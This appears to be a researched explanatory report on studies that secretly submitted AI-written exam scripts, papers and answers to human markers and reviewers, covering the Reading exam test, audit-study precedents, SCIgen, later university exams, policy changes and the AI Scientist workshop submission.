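# Submitting AI work unannounced to human examiners, reviewers, clients and contests as a test of capability

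## How hidden AI submissions work as a test

A hidden AI submission is machine-written work that someone places among people's work, in a system built to assess people, so that the usual assessors judge it. For example, the markers of a first-year psychology module share 311 anonymous exam scripts. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, wrote sixteen of them, which were submitted through the accounts of invented students. The markers don't know this when they grade the scripts against the marking scheme and report anything that looks like cheating. They are told only after the marking is over. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes this exam and four others like it, all held at the University of Reading in England in the summer of 2023.

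Similar tests have used peer reviewers, contest judges, paying clients and members of online forums. This report calls all of them "assessors". The people whose work they judge in the same round are the "comparison group". AI work is a blind submission if the assessors cannot tell from the procedure which work came from a machine. If, in addition, nobody has told them that any AI work is present, it is a covert placement, as it was at Reading. In an announced entry, organisers and participants know which entrant is the AI.

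### The steps

The tester first chooses an institution, which determines what kind of result is possible. A university exam yields a finely graded mark and hundreds of human scripts for comparison, while a journal yields a decision to accept or reject and two or three reports. The choice also affects how much working time the test takes up, because someone has to assess every extra item. The Reading team entered only exams for which it could bring in additional paid markers, and kept the AI scripts to about 5% of the total, partly because unedited answers from one model tend to resemble each other.

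The tester then has the system produce the work, and must decide how much human help to allow. A person who picks the topic, rewrites the prompt until the answer improves or repairs weak paragraphs becomes a co-author of the submission. Scarfe and colleagues used one standard prompt for each type of exam and barely edited the text.

The tester then selects which outputs to submit. This selection can change the result more than anything else in the design. Suppose a system writes an acceptable paper one time in ten. If it writes twenty papers, the chance that at least one is acceptable is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A tester with good judgement who submits the best of the twenty will probably report a success, but that success will be partly due to the tester's choice. The Reading team discarded no outputs, so its grades reflect GPT-4's typical answer to those prompts.

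Testers can disguise AI work with an invented name, a working account and the right file format, or they can edit the text itself. Some edits are small, such as deleting a reference list that no student would have added. Rewriting sentences because they sound mechanical is a larger change, and it makes the submission less representative of what the system produces.

After that the tester waits for the ordinary verdict and compares it with the verdicts on the comparison group. The main danger at this stage is contamination, which is anything that makes a score reflect something other than the ability being tested. The exam question and its answers may have been in the model's training data. People in the comparison group may also have used AI. The Reading students sat their exams at home, and Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some of the "human" scripts were written with AI help.

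The last step is debriefing, which means telling people after the study what the researchers hid from them and why. Debriefing also has a practical purpose, because fake work stays in the record unless someone withdraws it.

### What a benchmark lacks

Testing AI through hidden submissions is slow and awkward compared with the usual method, the benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a set scoring rule, run outside any real institution. It can test a model on thousands of questions in an afternoon, and anyone can run it again. A hidden submission test produces a few dozen verdicts at best, and the tester can hardly repeat it on people who now know about it.

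Submitting AI work unannounced gives the tester a standard that someone else has already set. No answer key exists for an essay, a research paper or a client's brief, so the maker of a benchmark has to invent a scoring rule and defend it. A university already has a rule and people trained to apply it. At Reading, markers who shared a module first graded a few scripts together until they agreed on what each grade meant. Real assessments also change from one round to the next. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes current benchmarks as mostly narrow and static, which adds to the worry that a high score reflects memorised answers or shortcuts.

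The test also comes with a ready-made comparison group of people who are trying to do well. Benchmark makers usually have to recruit people for a human baseline, and those recruits have little at stake, whereas a student's degree depends on their exam answers.

The remaining reason to hide the source is that readers can rate a text differently once they learn that a machine wrote it. When graders know that essays are by AI, their grades can reflect their opinion of AI as well as the quality of the essays. Hiding the source removes the effect of that opinion. Social scientists have worked with this idea for decades, and their experience shows its uses and limits.

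### Precedents without modern AI

*An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017) defines an audit study as a field experiment used mainly to test for discrimination where surveys and interviews would draw socially acceptable answers. Few employers will tell a researcher that they prefer white applicants, so the researcher applies for the job instead.

In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, to which they randomly assigned distinctively white or African-American names. Résumés with white names got about one callback in ten, and those with African-American names about one in fifteen. Earlier audits had sent pairs of actors to interviews. Bertrand and Mullainathan object that no two actors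 match in everything but race, and that actors who know a study's purpose may, perhaps without meaning to, behave in ways that produce the expected result, which a paper résumé cannot do. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Employers responded to 24% of the applications, almost three times the rate in the older study, which Kline and colleagues take as a sign that the fictitious candidates looked plausible.

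An audit study holds the work constant and varies the name to learn about the employer. AI testers also disguise the source of the work, but to learn about the machine, they remove the name as a factor and let the work vary. Each verdict depends on both the work and the person judging it, so treating it as a measurement of the work means assuming that the judging is reasonably consistent.

In *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982), Peters and Ceci took twelve research articles by psychologists from prestigious American departments, each from a different well-regarded journal. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months before. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised a resubmission, which left nine papers to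 go through review. The journals rejected eight of them, often for serious flaws in method.

Peters and Ceci changed the names on all twelve papers, so their result cannot separate prejudice against unknown institutions from inconsistency among reviewers. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who treats acceptance as a measure of quality. The journals rejected about 80% of submissions, so nine average manuscripts would have received about seven rejections. Nine papers that the same journals had already published received eight. The sample is tiny, but a tester who reports the result of a single AI submission has an even smaller one.

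The third precedent did involve a machine, though a very simple one. In 2005 three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, wrote SCIgen, a program that generates nonsense computer science papers. It builds sentences using a context-free grammar, a set of hand-written rules with slots that the program fills with technical vocabulary. The students submitted two of its papers to a conference whose emails had been annoying them. According to MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade*, the conference rejected one and accepted the other, "Rooter", as a "non-reviewed" paper, then withdrew the invitation after the story became public.

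No referee had approved "Rooter", so its acceptance was evidence only about the conference. The students wanted such evidence, and their page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, recommends using the program to generate submissions to conferences suspected of very low standards. Other people followed the recommendation or used the program for worse purposes. Two large publishers later removed more than 120 SCIgen papers from their sites, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* later found 243 SCIgen papers at 19 publishers.

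### Good work and unnoticed work

Those papers went unnoticed even though they were worthless. Reports of hidden AI submissions often confuse escaping detection with doing good work. Much of this confusion comes from Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose name many of these studies use (Scarfe and colleagues call theirs a "Turing Test" case study).

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described an imitation game for three players, in which an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. In the version that later researchers adopted, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to pick the person.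 In both versions, the interrogator's only job is to identify the players, and nobody grades the conversation.

An experiment by Jones and Bergen, with 1,023 games of up to five minutes each, shows that passing as human is very different from doing good work. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when its instructions told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and in 36% when the instructions left out the persona. The model was equally capable in both conditions, but its manner had changed. Interrogators probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and they most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts. Appearing ignorant helped a player pass as human, so a machine could lose by showing too much knowledge.

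An exam marker's main job, by contrast, is to judge how good the script is, and reporting suspected cheating is a side duty. One script therefore yields two measurements, the grade and whether the marker flags it. Scarfe and colleagues plot their modules on these two axes. Their worst case is AI work that earns full marks and goes unnoticed. They count full marks with certain detection as no worse than zero marks with certain detection, because the university catches the cheat either way. That is sensible if the concern is cheating, but in a test of capability those two results are opposite extremes.

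The measurements also interfere with each other. Guidance to the Reading markers listed answers that seemed "too good to be true" among the signs of misconduct, so a better script was more likely to be flagged. A marker who suspects a machine is no longer grading blind, because the marker's own guess acts as a label.

When AI work goes unnoticed, the text may carry no trace of its source, or the reader may have missed the trace, as Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues point out in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026). They showed people pairs of short answers to questions about a story, one by a person and one by a model, and measured how well the readers told them apart on a scale where zero means guessing. Readers asked to find the machine's answer scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against the newer GPT-5. Yet a simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation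 still separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 scored 2.09 when given the readers' task. The readers knew that one answer in every pair was a machine's, so a marker who doesn't know that AI work has been submitted will presumably miss more.

A claim based on a hidden submission needs to specify which measurement it rests on, such as the detection rate or the grade. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The grade has more construct validity as a measure of exam-writing skill than a low detection rate, which has very little. Predictive validity is a separate property, the degree to which a test result forecasts a later outcome outside the test, and a high grade does not guarantee it.

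### Who knows

Designs differ most in which of four groups know about the AI work before the verdict: the institution's leadership, the organisers of the particular exam or contest, the assessors, and the competitors whose work forms the comparison group. On a freelance market, the platform is the institution and the client is the assessor.

| Arrangement | Institution | Organisers | Assessors | Competitors | Example |
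|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced entry | Knows | Know | Usually know | Know which entrant is the AI | A contest with a named AI entrant |
| Blind submission with notice | Knows | Know | Know that AI work may be present, but not which items | May or may not know | The AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers |
| Covert placement with permission | Leaders know | A few know | Do not know | Do not know | Scarfe and colleagues |
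| Covert placement without permission | Does not know | Do not know | Do not know | Do not know | SCIgen; Peters and Ceci, with human work |

The assessors' column matters for the measurement because assessors who have been warned may read every item with more suspicion, including the human ones, and that can shift all the scores. The other columns mostly concern who had a chance to refuse. An ethics board, the committee that approves research on people (in North America an institutional review board, or IRB), may give permission on behalf of assessors who cannot be asked without spoiling the test, but a prank like SCIgen doesn't go through one. Competitors have the least say, and what they stand to lose depends on the institution. Sixteen extra scripts do little harm to other students if markers grade every script against a fixed standard, but if a contest has one prize or a conference has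 limited places, a machine's success takes a prize or place from someone else.

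## University exams marked by unsuspecting staff

### The Reading exams

In the summer of 2023, when GPT-4 was a few months old, the University of Reading treated any use of AI in an exam as misconduct. Scarfe and colleagues had the university's IT department create 33 accounts for invented students. During the exam period, two of the researchers used these accounts to submit 63 scripts written by GPT-4. The markers received them along with 1,134 scripts by real students. The exams were for five modules, which covered all three years of the psychology degree.

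Three of the modules required four short answers, each of up to 200 words, in two and a half hours. The other two required a 1,500-word essay in eight hours. Each prompt consisted of the exam question, a word count and an instruction to cite academic literature without adding a reference list. GPT-4 overran on short answers and fell short on essays, so the researchers asked for 160 words to get about 200, and for 2,000 words to get about 1,500. If an essay still stopped early, they told the model to continue and joined the pieces without writing a transition. On the short-answer papers, the first invented student answered questions one to four of the six, the next answered two to five, and so on, so that the scripts covered every question.

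A first marker, either an academic or a trained PhD student, graded each script without seeing a name. A moderator then read a random sample, plus every script that failed or that the first marker reported. Moderators check that the marking is consistent but do not regrade every script, so most of the AI scripts probably had only one reader.

The researchers did not ask the markers for consent. The lead of the university's ethics committee read the full protocol and classed the study as quality assurance, which exempted it from research ethics review but raised ethical problems of its own. The researchers then obtained unanimous approval from the pro vice-chancellor for education, the teaching deans, the co-chairs of a teaching committee and the head of the psychology school. Only a few other people knew, such as those who created the accounts or arranged paid cover for the extra marking.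 After analysing the results, the team invited all the markers to two sessions, chaired by the head of school, to explain the study and hear their views. Scarfe and colleagues report that the markers were very supportive.

### Four flags in 63 scripts

A script counted as detected if the marker reported it for any kind of poor academic practice, whether or not the report mentioned AI. Scarfe and colleagues' results by module were as follows.

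| Module | Format | Student scripts | AI scripts | AI scripts flagged | Flags mentioning AI | AI median grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, module 1 | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 | 1 | Above students' |
| First year, module 2 | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 | 0 | Above students', by almost a full degree class |
| Second year, module 1 | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 | 1 | Above students' |
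| Second year, module 2 | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 | 0 | Above students' |
| Final year | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Below students' |

Markers therefore missed 94% of the AI scripts, or 97% if a flag has to mention AI. The detection rate is uncertain because markers flagged only four of the 63 scripts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8% to 15.5%, and even that is too narrow, since it treats the scripts as independent when each marker presumably read several.

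Scarfe and colleagues don't report how often markers flagged real students' scripts, so the 6% rate for GPT-4's work is hard to interpret. If markers flagged 6% of all scripts, they did no better than chance at picking out GPT-4's work. If they flagged hardly any student scripts, the four flags show a weak ability to recognise AI. False alarms are plausible, because in another study of markers looking for AI scripts, described by FE Week, the supposed hallmarks of AI, such as superficial answers that drift from the question, also appeared in weaker students' work.

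Markers may also have suspected more scripts than they flagged. A reader commenting on Times Higher Education's *AI exam answers undetected and outperform students at UK campus* (2024) wondered whether some had recognised AI answers but not reported them, because they could not prove it or did not want the extra work. Some markers had checked suspicious scripts by comparing them with ChatGPT's answers to the exam questions or by running them through an online AI detector.

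None of the four flagged scripts was an essay, although the essay system compared each submission with a large database of sources and the short-answer system did not. Scarfe and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the missing check kept markers from flagging more scripts. But only 17 of the 63 scripts were essays, and four scripts flagged at random would include no essays about 27% of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence about either format.

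### Grades and the 83.4% figure

British universities group marks into classes about ten points wide. A mark of 70 or above is a first, one in the sixties is an upper second, and one in the fifties is a lower second. On average, GPT-4's scripts scored just over half a class higher than the students'. The gap was widest in a first-year module where GPT-4 earned firsts. Only 16% of student scripts scored higher than GPT-4's median grade on the same module.

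Scarfe and colleagues left the four flagged scripts out of all their grade plots, so the plots show grades only for AI work that went undetected. This probably matters little, because no module lost more than two scripts, and removing one or two grades from a tight cluster hardly changes the median.

The study also reports an 83.4% chance that the AI scripts on a module would outperform the same number of student scripts. The researchers calculated this by resampling the student scripts. For a module with 16 AI scripts, a computer picks 16 student scripts at random and checks whether GPT-4's median grade is higher than theirs. It then puts the student scripts back and repeats the draw, 100,000 times in all. The share of draws in which GPT-4's median was higher was nearly 100% in four modules and 19% in the final-year module.

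The overall figure fits an unweighted average of the five results, because four modules at about 99.5% and one at 19% average 83.4%. Such an average gives the three final-year scripts as much weight as the sixteen in a first-year module. Weighting each module by its number of AI scripts would raise the figure to about 96%.

Both percentages compare groups, so neither is the chance that a GPT-4 script beats a student's script. The larger the groups, the closer a moderate advantage comes to certainty. Suppose GPT-4's median is higher than the grades of 70% of the students on a module. A random group of fifteen students will then have a lower median than GPT-4 about 95% of the time, because at least eight of them would have to come from the top 30% to prevent it. In a random group of three, two students from the top 30% are enough, so GPT-4's median is higher only 78% of the time. The 16% figure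 is easier to use because it refers to individual scripts and does not depend on how many the researchers chose to submit.

The final-year result is weak evidence because there were only three scripts, so the median is one script's grade. One question on that module asked students to find a well-designed object and explain what made it good, with a picture. The researchers chose the object, a revolving door, and put it into the prompt, so a person had already done part of the task for that script. GPT-4 did better than the students on the second-year essay module, which had the same 1,500-word limit. This casts doubt on Times Higher Education's explanation that the essay format caused GPT-4's poor final-year result.

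Scarfe and colleagues suggest that advanced modules demand more abstract reasoning, which GPT-4 had difficulty with, but they are wary of drawing further conclusions from three scripts. A marking exercise by Richards and colleagues on a distance-learning computer science course gives the idea some support. According to a summary in *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (Ding, Soldà and colleagues, 2025), markers graded 90 anonymous scripts by students and ChatGPT. All of ChatGPT's undergraduate scripts passed, and all of its postgraduate scripts failed.

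### A supervised law exam at Wollongong

The Reading students may have used AI themselves, since they worked at home. Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, avoided that problem by using a supervised exam. He wanted to check OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 had outscored 90% of people taking the American bar exam. The university's *What happens when law students go head-to-head with GenAI?* discloses that he was also a consultant at OpenAI. He describes the test in the university's *I got generative AI to attempt an undergraduate law exam*.

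The exam was the three-hour final in criminal law, which 225 students took in 2023. It combined a case study, in which students judged whether a prosecution was likely to succeed, with a short essay and some short-answer questions. Alimardani generated ten papers, five of them from the exam questions alone. For the other five he added detailed prompts and legal material, including lecture transcripts and slides, according to InnovationAus' *Aussie study casts doubt on OpenAI benchmarks*. He and an assistant copied the answers by hand into official exam booklets under invented names and student numbers. Five tutors each marked two of these booklets among the real ones.

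The students averaged 66%, and the pass mark was 50%. Of the five AI papers written without detailed prompts, three failed and two barely passed, and on average they beat only 4.3% of the students. The papers written with detailed prompts scored 50%, 51.7%, 60%, 73.3% and 78%, an average of about 63%, and beat 39.9% of the class. According to the abstract of Alimardani's *Generative artificial intelligence vs. law students*, the AI answers were better than the students' on the essay question and worse on detailed legal analysis.

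The large difference between the two sets of papers shows how much a result can depend on what the tester gives the system. At Reading, GPT-4 beat most psychology students without any course material, whereas the criminal law papers written from the question alone did not pass reliably. But each condition had only five papers, and the ten law papers came from a mixture of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, so the averages do not describe any one model.

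When Alimardani interviewed the tutors after the marking, none of them had suspected that AI had written any of the papers. This is weaker evidence that AI answers are undetectable than it looks, because the tutors were marking handwritten booklets from a supervised hall, where nobody could have used a chatbot. Copying the answers by hand had also removed any formatting clues. In these circumstances, a tutor could reasonably attribute a strange answer to a confused student.

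### Later exams and newer models

Alimardani concluded that generative AI was not close to replacing people in tasks as demanding as this exam. Results from another law school soon made that conclusion look outdated. Professors at the University of Maryland, including Andrew Blair-Stanek and Donald Tobin, have repeatedly given AI their final exams and graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. GPT-4-turbo earned grades from B+ down to D. Three semesters later, in spring 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 earned three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B, according to The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025).

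The professors repeated the exercise in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. It earned two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors saw no clear improvement on o3 and suggest that performance may have plateaued, but they add that the small sample may simply be noisy. Eight grades are too few to show a modest gain, and grading on a curve leaves little room for improvement to show once a model is near the top of the class. Because the professors ran the experiment and graded the answers themselves, their series is a useful comparison for the hidden tests but not an example of one.

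Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, ran a test closer to Wollongong's at University College London (UCL). They used 33 questions from eight supervised, closed-book exams covering the whole first year of the mathematics degree. In March 2025 they put each question to the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT then used, and took the first five complete answers. They copied these by hand into 40 exam scripts and scanned the scripts into the university's marking system. As far as the researchers know, the markers were unaware of the AI answers when marking began. Unlike the Reading team, they had approval from a research ethics committee, and the head of department approved the extra marking.

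GPT-4o averaged 71.1, just inside the first class, and the 128 students who sat all eight exams averaged 69.1. The difference is small enough to be chance. The gaps were much wider in some individual modules. In Multivariable Calculus, which included a programming question, the model averaged 86.2 against the students' 63.7. In Integration it averaged 53.8 against 66.8, largely because it relied on theorems that students meet only in their third year, when the markers were testing whether students could prove results from the material taught so far. A model with the lecture notes might well have avoided this mistake.

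Walker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o was far more consistent than the students, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5 points overall against 15.1. Most of that difference comes from how they built the comparison. Students who are good at one module tend to be good at the others, so averaging eight modules leaves a wide gap between strong and weak students. The AI marks had no such link, because the researchers generated every answer separately and combined the marks afterwards. Averaging eight independent marks divides their spread by the square root of eight, or about 2.8, which would reduce GPT-4o's typical spread within a module from around 4.4 points to about 1.6. The model was also more consistent than students within each module, but by a smaller factor.

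At ETH Zurich, Ding and colleagues chose an exam meant to be hard even with outside help. Students on a third-year algorithms course had two weeks and all the course materials to solve four exercises and prove their solutions correct. The team added two scripts to each of two such exams, one by GPT-4o and one by o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

| Exam | Student scripts | Pass mark | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
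|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 134 | 50% | 46%, ahead of 18% of students | 62%, ahead of 36% |
| Second | 122 | 60% | 56%, ahead of 6% of students | 92%, ahead of 58% |

The graders learned of the experiment afterwards and all gave permission to use the results. One had suspected while grading that an answer was written by AI. The others said they could see no difference between the AI answers and the students', even after learning which were which.

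Ding and colleagues call their results a realistic lower bound, since they used simple prompts and mostly withheld the course notes. But a member of the teaching team generated three answers to each exercise and submitted the best, which helped the model because someone who helps teach the course can judge a proof better than most students can. GPT-4o failed both exams by four points even with this advantage. The team also removed headings, bullet points and repeated problem statements that would have revealed the model's use, but did not change the reasoning.

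The team also examined whether o1-preview had solved the problems or recalled similar ones from its training. For one exercise, the instructor had disguised a well-known logic problem as a question about electrical circuits, and o1-preview recognised it and answered well. On an older exercise, which a textbook had stated incorrectly and for which the researchers could find no solution online, it produced a fluent but incoherent argument. Ding and colleagues treat this as only a hint that the model relied on recall. It is a single exercise, and the model may have failed because the exercise is difficult.

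Other researchers used old student work instead of a live exam to get a cleaner comparison. *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance on Medical School Essay-Style Concept Appraisal* compared GPT-4's answers to ten retired medical school questions with answers students had written before such models were available, so the students could not have used them. In a 2026 pilot study, *Susceptibility of Assessment Types to AI-Generated Content in Digital Health*, academic staff marked old student assignments and ChatGPT's versions without knowing which was which. These markers were taking part in research, though, and no student's degree depended on their grades.

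### How universities have changed assessment

Walker and colleagues conclude that questions written for a supervised exam are unfit for an unsupervised one, but colleagues at other universities told them that such questions are used anyway, partly to save money. In 2024 the think tank Policy Exchange sent freedom of information requests to 120 British universities, and 78% relied on remote online exams for marks that counted. Only 10% of institutions used online supervision for all such exams, and about a third of the policies covering them did not mention generative AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report*.

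The University of Reading's *AI generated exam answers go undetected in real world blind test* reports that the university issued new advice to staff and students because of the study. Scarfe told Times Higher Education that detection was "the wrong way to look at it", and many institutions now agree. In *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, Ansari (2026) coded 55 policy documents, most from universities. Of the 23 that took a position on AI detectors, 16 rejected them and one required them. Only four of the 55 prohibited AI by default, while 31 named categories of permitted use. Nearly half of the documents were British and nine came from a single university, so the counts do not represent universities in general. They also describe written policy, which may differ from what staff and students do.

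Ansari finds universities moving towards two-lane assessment. Students in one lane work under controlled conditions that show what they can do unaided, while those in the other may use AI and are marked on what they produce with it. The University of Glasgow's *GenAI for Assessment Guidance in Academic Year 2026-27* similarly distinguishes unsupervised assessment from supervised assessment, where students may not use AI unless the instructions expressly allow it.

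Pressure on English universities increased in November 2026, when their regulator, the Office for Students, published *Making AI work for students* (2026) with Advance HE, a higher education charity. The research draws on more than 300 students and academic staff, according to a blog post of the same title (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026). The regulator now expects "secure" assessment, which in many cases will mean testing without AI, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). It can impose sanctions on universities that fail to meet its requirements (EconoTimes, *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable*, 2026).

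Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, objected to this in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), arguing that exams without technology are a poor test of students' skills. In *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, Rust (2026) responded to the regulator's advice by arguing that secure assessment need not mean the end of coursework. Ding and colleagues had proposed a similar compromise, in which take-home exams would count for less of the final grade and serve more as practice, alongside supervised exams.

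Business schools have also responded by reviving oral defences of written work, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026). At the University of California, Berkeley, the mathematician Richard Borcherds now gives credit for handing homework in and no longer grades whether it is correct. He admits this is not a very good system, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*. Greenwood also cites a Cornell University survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 American public universities, in which 9% said they had used AI to cheat.

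These changes make the Reading study hard to repeat. A supervised exam provides a comparison group that has worked without AI, but an outsider cannot upload a script to it. Someone inside the university has to copy out the answers and add them to the pile, as the lecturers at Wollongong and UCL did, which is impossible in an oral exam. AI work is still easy to submit as unsupervised coursework. But where students may use AI, the hidden script is marked alongside work written with AI help, so its grade no longer shows how AI compares with people working alone.

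## Peer review with the organisers' permission

A research paper, unlike an exam answer, has to add something new. In early 2025 a team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the universities of British Columbia and Oxford tested whether a machine could write a paper that reviewers would accept. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three papers by its system, the AI Scientist, to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. One of the papers scored high enough to be accepted.

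The team's two accounts of the test differ on points that affect what the result means. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) described the test in a technical report in April. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) described it again in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in Nature in March. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) released a longer version of the Nature paper under the same title, with a detailed supplement.

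### How the system writes a paper

The AI Scientist coordinates existing language models, which produce the ideas, code and text. For this test, the team gave it the theme from the workshop's website. The system wrote research proposals, each with a title, a hypothesis, a summary of earlier work and a list of experiments. Before finalising a proposal, it had to search Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, to check whether the idea was new.

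It then ran the experiments as a tree search, trying many versions of an experiment and building on the best ones. According to the team's 2025 report, a language model writes a plan for each attempt and the code to carry it out, and the computer runs the code. If the code crashes, the system saves the error message and marks the attempt as buggy. If the code works, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images inspects the graphs. If a graph is unclear or misleading, the system also marks the attempt as buggy. The system then picks several attempts to continue from in parallel. It tries to repair buggy attempts and improve working ones, and a language model judges which working ones look most promising.

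The search has four stages, and the best attempt from each becomes the starting point for the next. The system first gets a simple version of the experiment to run, then tunes its settings, then carries out the main research plan. In the last stage it removes or changes parts of the method to see which ones matter. It also repeats the best experiments with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), so the paper can report averages and spreads. The system makes all these choices itself, so they are part of the ability under test, unlike the choices people make among finished papers.

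Finally, the system writes the whole manuscript in one pass, then revises it using feedback on its length and on whether the figures match their captions. Each paper takes between several hours and about 15 hours. The models behind the workshop papers are now old. The 2025 report lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing code and OpenAI's GPT-4o for feedback. The Nature paper describes a version that uses Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, models released after the workshop's reviews were due.

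### The workshop and the agreement

The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), collects papers of up to four pages on cases where deep learning did not work as hoped. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) says the team chose it for its broad scope. It also defends the choice against critics who see negative results as failed science, arguing that researchers publish too few of them. That is a good reason to hold such a workshop, but the venue also suited a system whose ideas often fail, because a failed idea could still make an acceptable paper.

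The team had permission from ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers, and approval from the University of British Columbia's behavioural research ethics board. After talking to the organisers, it limited the number of papers to three to avoid overburdening the reviewers. Everyone agreed in advance that the team would withdraw all three after review, whatever the outcome, so that no fully AI-generated paper would enter the scientific record before researchers had agreed on rules for such work. The agreement also meant that no human author could lose a place to an AI-generated paper.

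The most successful paper, on a training method called compositional regularisation, received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions, or roughly 19th out of 43. The workshop accepted about 30 papers (70%), so it was comfortably above the cutoff. In a later announcement, Sakana AI said the paper had scored higher than 55% of the human-authored papers. The other two papers, on mislabelled training data and on detecting crop pests, fell below the cutoff.

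The workshop never formally accepted the best paper. Acceptance normally requires a meta-review, in which the organisers weigh the reviewers' scores and make the final decision. They skipped this step because they knew the team would withdraw the paper. Sakana AI acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected it, but according to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

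### How much the reviewers knew

Before reviewing began, the organisers told reviewers in ICBINB's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) that three of the 43 submissions were AI-generated and that a reviewer might get one, though this was unlikely. Anyone who preferred not to review such papers could email the organisers by 11 February, more than two weeks before reviews were due, and have the papers reassigned.

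The team's own account is less consistent. Its 2025 report states that reviewers could opt out and knew in advance that some submissions might be AI-generated, but also that they "were informed of the experiment only after peer review". The guidelines show that the warning went out beforehand, so the second statement is either a mistake or refers to details that reviewers learned later, such as which papers were AI-generated. The Nature paper omits the second statement.

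Reviewers were therefore warned about AI papers but not told which ones they were, whereas the test at Reading was covert. The warning may have made reviewers more suspicious of every paper, but those most hostile to AI papers were probably the most likely to opt out, which would have left a more tolerant group.

### From 161 ideas to three papers

In the 2025 report, the team describes how people chose the three papers. The system first generated about twenty ideas on core machine learning topics. The team then asked it for ideas on practical problems, in areas such as agriculture and public health, and got about twenty more. People picked two core ideas and one applied idea. The system ran its full process on each idea several times with different random seeds, producing a complete manuscript each time. People then read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea.

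The supplement by Yamada and colleagues contains exact counts, which are much higher for the ideas. The table lists these counts alongside the scores in the reviews the team published and the team's own scores for the papers by workshop standards.

| Paper | Ideas generated | Experiments run | Write-ups produced | Reviewers' scores | Team's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 | 6, 7, 6 | 5 |
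| Mislabelled data | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | 3, 7, 4 | 3 |

By this count, the three papers came from 161 ideas, 30 experiments and 37 write-ups. The number of ideas is higher than the earlier figure of forty mostly because the supplement lists 136 ideas for the applied topics instead of about twenty.

The stated reasons for choosing a paper also changed. In the 2025 report, the team says it picked ideas for their fit with the workshop and potential interest, and manuscripts for "overall coherence and scientific quality". Sakana AI similarly wrote that it submitted the top three, taking diversity and quality into account. In Nature, Lu and colleagues list three criteria: the idea had to fit the workshop, the code had to run and correctly implement the idea, and the formatting had to be correct. According to the supplement, the formatting check covered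 such things as missing citations, page limits and duplicate figures.

The two descriptions imply very different amounts of human help. A tester who only screens for formatting faults adds little judgement, because a simple program could catch most of them. A tester who looks for the manuscript with the best science does the reviewers' job in advance and submits only the work most likely to satisfy them.

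The submitted papers suggest that the team did not apply the later checklist strictly. The paper on mislabelled data went to the reviewers with duplicate figures and with question marks in place of citations, although the supplement lists both among the faults the team filtered out. One reviewer complained about the missing references and said the paper looked like a late draft. The team may have had no cleaner version to send, since it had only seven write-ups of that idea.

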